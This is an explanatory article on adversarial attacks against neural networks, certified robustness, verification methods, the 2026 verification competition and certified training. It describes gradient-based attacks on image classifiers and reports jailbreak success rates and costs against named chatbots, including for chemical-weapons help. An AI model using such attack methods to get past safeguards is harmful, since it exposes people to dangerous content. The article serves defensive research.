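# Certified defences against adversarial attacks, and how long an AI system can be expected to resist

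## Adversarial attacks and what a certificate promises

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input that makes the system give a wrong or forbidden answer. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of object in a photograph. Classifiers are now usually neural networks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. Researchers can produce such proofs for image classifiers when the changes are small. For the large language models behind chatbots, the proofs cover only narrow cases, and developers mostly test a model's safeguards by paying people to attack it.

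### Small changes, wrong answers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one in the published sample "ostrich".

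A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published a better-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, had labelled "panda", and the network then labelled it "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

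The method is cheap. Every network in training has a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and calculus gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise it. The attacker computes these directions once and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small shifts adding up. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, an attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε can shift the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, each value shifts the score by an average of 0.00007, and together they shift it by 10.5. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small shifts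 to add up in the same way.

Random noise does far less damage, because its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A classifier can therefore pass many random tests even when a tiny change to any input could make it fail.

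The jailbreak, a text input that bypasses a language model's safeguards so that it produces harmful content, corresponds loosely to an attack on an image classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attack on an image has a clear test of success (the change is small and the label is wrong), whereas "harmful" has no formal definition. Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on how much the input can change. An attacker has to keep an image close to the original, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier. A chatbot should refuse to help build a weapon whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker can try any prompt, including role-play, long conversations and strings of gibberish.

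A single harmful answer may be of little use to the person who obtains it, so developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines these as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific information. The paper argues that making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and that a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Ordinary jailbreaks still work on the newest models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that one attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

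### Threat models and distances

No defence can stop an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker can do, what they know and what resources they have. Researchers in this field usually assume a white-box setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as a setting where the attacker knows the network's design, its weights and the details of the defence, and lacks only the outcome of any random choices the defence makes while running. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

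What the attacker may do to an input fixes the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions that the threat model allows. It is usually a ball, meaning every point x' whose distance from the original x is at most ε. The number ε is the radius. Three ways of measuring distance matter here, and a change to just three pixels, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, is enough to tell them apart:

- The largest change to any pixel, written L∞, is 0.2.
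- The Euclidean length, written L2, is the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.3.
- The number of items changed, written L0, is 3.

Counting items is the best way to measure changes to text, because a word can't change by a fractional amount such as 0.1. For example, the tutorial by Delattre and Cao (2025) in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* describes a defence against attackers who add at most d tokens (words or pieces of words) to a prompt.

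Radii in different measures cannot be compared directly. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and an attacker who changes each of them by 0.1 covers a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Researchers also use all these measures as stand-ins for "any change a person would not notice", for which no one has a formula. Rando and colleagues call resistance to changes within such a radius necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

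### The property and its proof

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. Write F(x) for its answer on x. The classifier is robust at x with radius ε if

F(x') = F(x) for every x' within distance ε of x.

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one particular x. Most proofs use the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen class and the runner-up. If "panda" scores 4.1 and "gibbon" 2.9, the margin is 1.2. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the task as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If that minimum is positive, the answer never changes within the ball. An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum, since any altered image the attacker finds shows that the margin can fall at least that far, while a proof gives a lower bound. If the proof shows that no allowed change can reduce the panda's margin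 by more than 1.0, the image is certified. If it can only show that the reduction is at most 1.5, it doesn't settle whether the answer can change, because the true largest reduction may still be less than 1.2.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the property holds for a trained network. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standards for judging one. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either standard is easy to meet alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

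Suppose a program runs an attack and returns "true" when the attack fails. Szász and colleagues note that this program is complete, because it returns "true" whenever no adversarial example exists. A certificate must be sound, and this program is not, because the attack may miss an adversarial example that does exist. Completeness takes a great deal of computation on deep networks, so most practical verifiers give it up. Certificates that rely on random noise also relax soundness slightly, accepting a stated chance of error such as 0.1%.

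These ideas give three percentages for a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at that radius. The true robust accuracy, which is seldom known, lies between the certified figure and the empirical one. For a fixed network, better attacks can only lower the empirical figure and better verifiers can only raise the certified one.

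A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, and Wong and Kolter (2017) note in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that this answer may be the wrong class. The definition of certified accuracy therefore has to include the word "correctly".

### A certificate worked by hand

The proof is short for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier computes a score, w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The score is also the margin. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the answer is "yes".

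Now let an attacker add a change r. The score moves by w·r, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that movement is never larger than the length of w times the length of r. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. To wipe out a score of 12 the attacker therefore needs a change of length at least 12/5 = 2.4. In general the certified radius is

|w·x + b| / (length of w).

The bound is exact. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the shortest successful attack, which moves the input straight towards the boundary between the classes. Here the change (−1.44, −1.92), of length 2.4, moves the input to (1.56, 0.08), where the score is zero, and moving any further in the same direction flips the answer. With more than two classes, the same calculation is repeated for each rival class, dividing the gap in scores by the length of the difference between the two weight lists. The radius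 is the smallest result.

If each input may move by at most ε, the score can fall by up to (3 + 4)ε, so the radius in the largest-change measure is 12/7, or about 1.71. For the number of items changed, suppose the inputs must stay between 0 and 4. Changing only the first can lower the score to 3, and changing only the second can lower it to 4, so the answer is safe against one changed item. Changing both can lower the score to −5, so the answer is not safe against two.

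These radii look large because the example has only two inputs. For the image with 150,000 pixel values, if every weight has size 0.01 and the score is still 12, the Euclidean radius is about 3.1. But the weights' sizes sum to 1,500, so the largest-change radius is only 0.008, roughly the size of the change that switched the label from panda to gibbon. A deep network has no such formula because its slope varies from point to point, so proofs have to bound the slope or the outputs over the entire ball.

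### Why researchers turned to proofs

Until 2018, the evidence for a defence was nearly always that known attacks failed against it. Wong and Kolter describe two cases in which new attacks overturned such evidence. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened outputs, stopped adversarial examples until Carlini and Wagner designed a stronger attack. Other researchers argued that adversarial examples stopped working under realistic rotation and scaling, but a later attack produced examples that withstood both.

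The most thorough demolition came from Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them owed their apparent strength to the fact that they spoiled the gradient, the directional information an attacker follows. Some, for instance, cleaned up the image with a step that calculus cannot handle. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network as it stood and, when computing the gradient, pretended that the cleaning step left the image alone. This is an adaptive attack, one that its designers build with knowledge of the defence it faces. With this and similar tricks they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, and four of the nine ended at 0% accuracy. (For two of those four the figure leaves out the adversarial training that the defence's designers combined with it.)

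One defence that held up was adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against pixel changes of up to 0.031. But that figure is empirical, and the failure of the attacks that were tried does not prove that no other attack would succeed.

Athalye and colleagues set aside two defences from the same conference because they came with proofs. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed one of them in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which aimed to end what they called the arms race. They observed that training against a particular attack reduces the damage done by that attack, which may be far less than the worst possible damage. They instead computed an upper bound on the worst damage and trained the network to reduce that bound. Their network had only one hidden layer. On MNIST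 its clean accuracy was 95.8%. Its certified accuracy was at least 65%, meaning that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

Wong and Kolter worked on the same problem at the same time, and their method also handled deeper networks and the convolutional layers common in image recognition. They certified an error below 5.8% at the same radius. Hein and Andriushchenko had already proved guarantees in Euclidean distance for two-layer networks in 2017. MNIST is an easy data set, though, and progress beyond it has been slow. Rando and colleagues still consider robustness to small changes largely unsolved.

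### Distance and time

A certificate holds however clever, rich or patient the attacker is, because it covers every point in the ball, including points that nobody would ever find. It guarantees nothing outside the ball, and it doesn't indicate how long an attacker would need to find a break there. Resistance time is the time until a first successful break by a stated population of attackers. Attacker effort is the amount of time, queries, computation or money that break takes.

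A larger radius need not make an attack take longer to find. Anyone who knows the weights of the linear classifier above can write down the nearest successful attack with a one-line formula, and computing it takes no longer for a radius of 2,400 than for one of 2.4. Timings by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest the same for neural networks. Relative to the size of the image, the change that fooled GoogLeNet was about a hundred times smaller than the one that fooled a simple digit classifier. Finding the smaller change took 800 milliseconds on a graphics card, while finding the larger one took 110 milliseconds on a laptop without one.

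Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, deny that a certificate measures the effort an attack needs, and add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search. Elsewhere, the same paper calls the size of the certified region a reliable proxy for that effort. The denial seems sounder, at least for attackers who know the model.

Testers usually have no radius to report for jailbreaks, so they report a cost in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, so it gives only a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking them. A certificate guarantees that a model's answer won't change if the input changes by less than a set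 amount. Even with that guarantee, resistance time, which is how long it takes to find a successful attack, still has to be measured.

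## Proving that a trained network is robust

The formula for a linear classifier's radius does not work for a deep network, because the network's margin is not a linear function of the input. The nonlinearity comes from the network's units. In most networks that researchers verify, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number s, then outputs ReLU(s), short for "rectified linear unit", which is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. If every s stayed on one side of zero throughout the perturbation set, the network would be linear there and the formula would apply. The difficulty comes from the undecided units, whose s can fall on either side of zero within the set.

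A network with one undecided unit is enough to show the methods:

y = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, for x from −1 to 1.

A network with one ReLU unit can compute y = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 if the −x reaches the output through a connection that skips the unit. If y is the margin, the input x = 0 is robust with radius 1 when y is positive for every x from −1 to 1. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and y = 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5. When x is zero or positive, the two x terms cancel and y = 0.5. The input is therefore robust with radius 1. This is easy to check for one unit, but a network with a million units needs a mechanical procedure.

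### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the procedure that needs the least computation. It starts from the range of each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, adding the lowest values of the terms to get the lower bound and the highest values to get the upper bound. For y = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, with x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The true range of y is 0.5 to 1.5.

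The lower bound of −0.5 is too loose to prove anything, because it combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0, with −x = −1, which requires x to be 1. Intervals give the range of each quantity separately and leave out how the quantities vary together. In a deep network, every layer repeats this error on ranges that earlier layers have already widened. Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but in an ordinarily trained network they are usually too wide to be useful.

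### Linear bounds on each unit

The CROWN family of methods keeps the connection between quantities by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, give the upper line for an undecided unit whose s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive:

ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

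This line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower bound is ReLU(s) ≥ αs, which holds for any α between 0 and 1. A decided unit, whose input s cannot change sign, needs no approximation because its output is exactly s or exactly 0.

Putting the lower line into the example gives y ≥ 0.5 − (1 − α)x. The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals α − 0.5. Setting α = 0 gives −0.5, no better than intervals, while α = 1 gives 0.5, the true minimum. Any α above 0.5 makes the bound positive, which is enough for a proof. The upper line, (x + 1)/2, gives y ≤ 1 − x/2, whose maximum of 1.5 is also the true maximum of y.

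The method called α-CROWN searches for the best α for each unit by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can weaken the proof but can't make it wrong. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, set out what it does at each layer of a deep network:

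1. It computes the range of every unit's s, using the bounds it has already proved for earlier layers.
2. It replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line. If the unit raises the margin, this is the lower line, and if the unit reduces the margin, it is the upper one.
3. It substitutes these lines into the layer before, and keeps going back until it has a lower bound on the margin written in the inputs alone, of the form c·x + d.

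The verifier then finds the smallest value of c·x + d over the ball, as it would for a linear classifier. Because c·x + d never exceeds the real margin, a positive minimum certifies the input.

The ranges in step 1 matter a great deal. Suppose y feeds another ReLU unit. Linear bounds put y between 0.5 and 1.5, so the new unit is decided and loses no precision. Intervals put y between −0.5 and 2.5, which leaves the new unit undecided, and the error spreads.

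### Splitting the undecided units

The best α is enough to prove the example, but in larger networks the lines leave gaps that no choice of α can close. Branch-and-bound closes them by picking an undecided unit and treating s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0 as separate cases, so that the unit is decided in each. In the example, if x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and y = 0.5. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and y = 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. Since y is positive in both cases, the proof is complete.

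Splitting works here because the verifier replaces ReLU with the exact line in each case. For x from 0 to 1, plain interval arithmetic would still put ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and 0, so it would return the same lower bound of −0.5 as before.

For a unit deep inside a network, a condition such as s ≤ 0 does not translate into a simple range for each input. β-CROWN handles the condition with a multiplier, β, which is zero or positive. In the case x ≤ 0, the product βx is never positive, so adding it to 0.5 − x cannot raise the total, and y ≥ 0.5 − x + βx. With β = 1 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, even if x can take any value from −1 to 1. Each split adds one such multiplier, and the verifier tunes the βs together with the αs.

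A case is verified if its lower bound on the margin is positive. If an attack finds an input with a negative margin in one of the cases, that input is a counterexample and the whole search ends. Any other case has to be split again. With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Once every unit in a case is decided, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly, so with unlimited time the method is complete.

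A larger radius widens every range, so more ranges include zero. According to Chiu and colleagues, the number of undecided units grows rapidly with the radius and the linear bounds get looser, so verifiers of this type work well at small radii but less well at larger ones.

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

The exponential count reflects the difficulty of the certification problem itself, not just a weakness of branch-and-bound. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for ReLU networks as NP-complete, a result that goes back to Katz and colleagues (2017). A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and anyone can check a proposed one by running the network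 once.

3-SAT is one of the best-known NP-complete problems. Given a formula, which is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the task is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turns such formulas into networks. Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a formula with v letters and c clauses needs a hidden layer of c + 2v units.

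The clause above fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the single unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. Two more units per letter can penalise values strictly between 0 and 1, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at both ends of the range and positive in between. An input that brings all the failures and penalties to zero exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known method can do. Every known complete verifier can take exponential time, so in the worst case doubling the time limit allows only one more round of splitting.

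But the theorem is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Four verifiers solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 letters, within about 100 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues also report on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 units, and when researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 properties within 116 seconds each, and many runs took less than two seconds.

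Verifiers still run out of time on some properties of image classifiers. One contributor to the competition trained six classifiers with methods meant to make verification easier, then ran a leading verifier on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier failed to decide 2,994 of them, about 5%. For one of the networks, it failed to decide 14%.

### Semidefinite relaxations

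The linear bounds lose precision partly because they treat each unit separately. Showing this takes two units with shared inputs, a pair that Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, use as an illustration:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, and linear bounds give 3. The linear bound is too high because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each unit receives 1 and should output 1, but the upper line allows each 1.5.

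A semidefinite relaxation also constrains products of quantities. It starts by describing the ReLU exactly with the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0, the last of which forces z to be either 0 or s. The verifier then replaces every product of two quantities with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, when written in the new variables, must not be negative. Actual products always satisfy this condition, so the bound is sound, but it may still be loose because some impossible combinations satisfy the condition too. For the two units above, the bound falls from 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

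Semidefinite methods need a lot of memory and computation. A network with 10,000 units needs a matrix with about 100 million entries, and for standard solvers the computation in each step grows with the cube of the matrix's width. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 units, even with specialised solvers, while linear bound propagation can handle millions. Most semidefinite methods also solve a separate problem for each incorrect label, so an image with 1,000 possible labels requires solving 999 problems.

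In 2026, researchers tried several ways to reduce the computation that semidefinite methods need. Boyer and colleagues handle all the rival classes in a single optimisation and remove the decided units from the matrix. Maleki and colleagues apply the semidefinite condition only to chosen pairs of quantities, which gives bounds between the linear and semidefinite ones in tightness. They also try faster methods first and use slower ones only on classes that remain unproved. On a small digit classifier, this reduced the average time by up to 86% compared with a full semidefinite method and certified as many images.

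Zhang and colleagues aimed for precision instead. They tightened the relaxation by also requiring the matrix entries to be non-negative, and solved it in a compressed form. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, their method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. Without the compression, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 layers of 11 units. The compressed problem can have false optima, so each answer needs a further check before it counts as a bound, and for now that check is as large as the original problem. Theorists have proved that semidefinite relaxations are exact in some simple cases, and *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) lists three from earlier work, all with one layer: a single unit, an ellipsoidal perturbation set, and a box in which each input feeds its own unit. All these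 results are for networks far simpler than a practical image classifier.

The most useful result so far adds semidefinite information to the CROWN procedure. Ordinary α-CROWN computes its linear bounds over a box of ranges. The corners of a box around a Euclidean ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 32 times as far for a layer of 1,000 units. Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted ellipsoid that a layer's weights turn the ball into, and replace the full semidefinite condition with a stricter one that takes much less computation to check.

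They tested this on five networks whose training did not restrict their slopes. On one CIFAR-10 network, at a Euclidean radius of 32/255, attacks left 63.5% of the test images correctly classified, so no verifier could certify more than that. β-CROWN certified 12.5%, taking about two minutes per image, while the new method with branch-and-bound certified 49% in under a minute per image. On a digit classifier, where at most 98.5% could be certified, β-CROWN certified 2.5% and the new method 96.5%. So for Euclidean distance, much of the apparent fragility of networks was due to weak verification.

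### The 2026 verification competition

The yearly competition VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison of verifiers. An instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits may generally total no more than six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

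α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won in 2026 with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers. NeuralSAT lost third place through penalties. The organisers counted 94 of its answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, which reduced its scores on two benchmarks to zero. By the same scoring rule it would otherwise have reached about 1,866.

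*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 there were thirteen tools. The main track, made up of benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for, grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and added VGG16, a large image classifier that had been in the secondary track. The organisers also introduced a richer format for stating properties, including ones that involve several networks, and a stricter check on counterexamples that rounding errors make doubtful. Because of these changes, progress can't be measured directly by comparing the two years' scores.

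α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. One benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplied 1,080 of these instances, and without it the share is 91%. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, including aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection, the 3-SAT networks and VGG16. The table shows the share of instances that the three leading tools solved in the other 11.

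| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects under camera motion | 100 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Power-grid optimisation | 69 | 99% | 96% | 58% |
| Networks with hidden counterexamples | 60 | 98% | 88% | 35% |
| Image generators | 21 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Object detection | 72 | 92% | 89% | 69% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 89% | 89% | 55% |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 180 | 84% | 84% | 83% |
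| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 80% | 49% | 2% |
| Classifiers trained for verification | 60 | 63% | 55% | 27% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% |

These percentages count counterexamples as well as proofs, so they are not certified accuracies. Of the 3,164 instances α,β-CROWN solved, 1,182 were counterexamples. On the traffic signs, every instance that any tool solved was a counterexample. The contributors also select instances for difficulty. For CIFAR-100, for example, they left out images that the basic CROWN method could already verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although Vibecheck did nearly as well as α,β-CROWN on most of those.

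An entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some of that gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics card.

The largest network was VGG16, with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and Vibecheck proved 16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. But some of these properties let the attacker change only one pixel, so they are far easier to prove than one would expect for a network this large. Other large networks had few inputs. The image generators had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier could divide up the input range instead of the units.

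The two vision transformers in the competition were much smaller, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, and their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU layers because they multiply computed quantities together. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds for each.

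A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 and received full marks. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the contributors had already removed images for which they could find one, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances, so 123 is the safer figure. Another entry, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but it still got full marks on two benchmarks. To remedy this, Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring each verifier to produce a proof whenever it reports that a property holds.

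## Training and building networks that can be certified

Even the best verifiers can prove almost nothing about the robustness of networks trained by most methods. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images, for up to ten minutes each. At a radius of 2/255, where an attacker can change each pixel value by up to two steps in an 8-bit image, the network correctly classified 73.3% of all test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The verifier certified 1.2% of the 500 images at that radius and none at 8/255.

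For most of the images in between, the attacks failed and the verifier timed out. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point an attack finds, but it does not keep the ranges of values inside the network narrow, so too many units could be either active or inactive. Researchers avoid this problem by training on the verifier's bounds or by building a network whose slope has a known limit.

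### Training on the bound

Ideally, a network would train on its worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, but computing that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input an attack finds, which may be lower than the worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Raghunathan and colleagues did for their network with one hidden layer.

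With interval bounds, the training program calculates the lowest margin that the intervals allow against each rival class. It then puts these margins into the usual formula for the loss:

loss = log(1 + the sum of e^(−margin) over the rival classes).

The one-unit network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, has a margin y of at least 0.5 for x from −1 to 1, so its true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.47. Interval bounds give a lowest margin of −0.5 and therefore a loss of 0.97. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights on x. For y = 0.4·ReLU(x) − 0.4x + 0.5, the interval bound on the lowest margin is 0.1, so intervals alone now certify the input. But shrinking the weights also flattens the network, reducing its margin at x = −1 from 1.5 to 0.9.

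In a real classifier, this flattening reduces clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a network trained with interval bounds that reaches 67.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255. An adversarially trained network with the same design reaches 88.7% clean accuracy.

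In most experiments, tighter bounds such as CROWN's have trained worse networks than interval bounds, even though they exaggerate the loss less. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to optimisation, because with tighter bounds the loss jumps as the weights change and is hard to reduce step by step. Interval training also produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight.

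The rule has exceptions, though. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned it carefully in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for pure intervals. At 8/255, certified accuracy was about one percentage point higher with pure intervals. So the advantage of loose bounds seems to depend on the radius, and perhaps on how carefully the alternative is tuned.

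### Mixing attacks with bounds

The best recent methods train on something between the attack's loss and the interval loss. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (interval loss).

SABR, another of these methods, computes intervals over a small box around the attacked input instead of over the whole perturbation set. Neither loss is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the finished network separately, so a poor training loss can only reduce the number of inputs that the verifier can certify.

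The weight α is usually small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered α, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

Their own method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack's loss with a distillation loss, which trains the network to match a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. It computes a probability for each class from the clean image, and the student is trained to produce the same probabilities on the attacked image. The interval loss applies only to the student. This may help because the teacher sets a finite target, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin between class scores grows. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's ideal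 margin between them is log 8, about 2.1, and a larger margin does not reduce the distillation loss.

De Palma's CC-Dist also uses a teacher, but the student copies the values in the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its probabilities. In a direct comparison by Melis and colleagues, CC-Dist's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher on average, while AD-CERT certified 3.5 points more. At 2/255, CC-Dist certified 59.8% in this comparison, below the 64.4% De Palma reports. The most important settings were the same in both cases, and Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference. They found a similar pattern with other teachers, but say further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap.

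The table gives the best results on the three standard tests, with the size of each perturbation measured by its largest change to any pixel value. Every network except SortNet is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with ReLU units. The verifier was α,β-CROWN for AD-CERT and the re-tuned networks, and OVAL, a similar program, for CC-Dist. A dash means the comparison gives no AutoAttack figure.

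| Test | Method | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| | MTL-IBP, re-tuned | 79.9% | – | 64.5% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| | AD-CERT's teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
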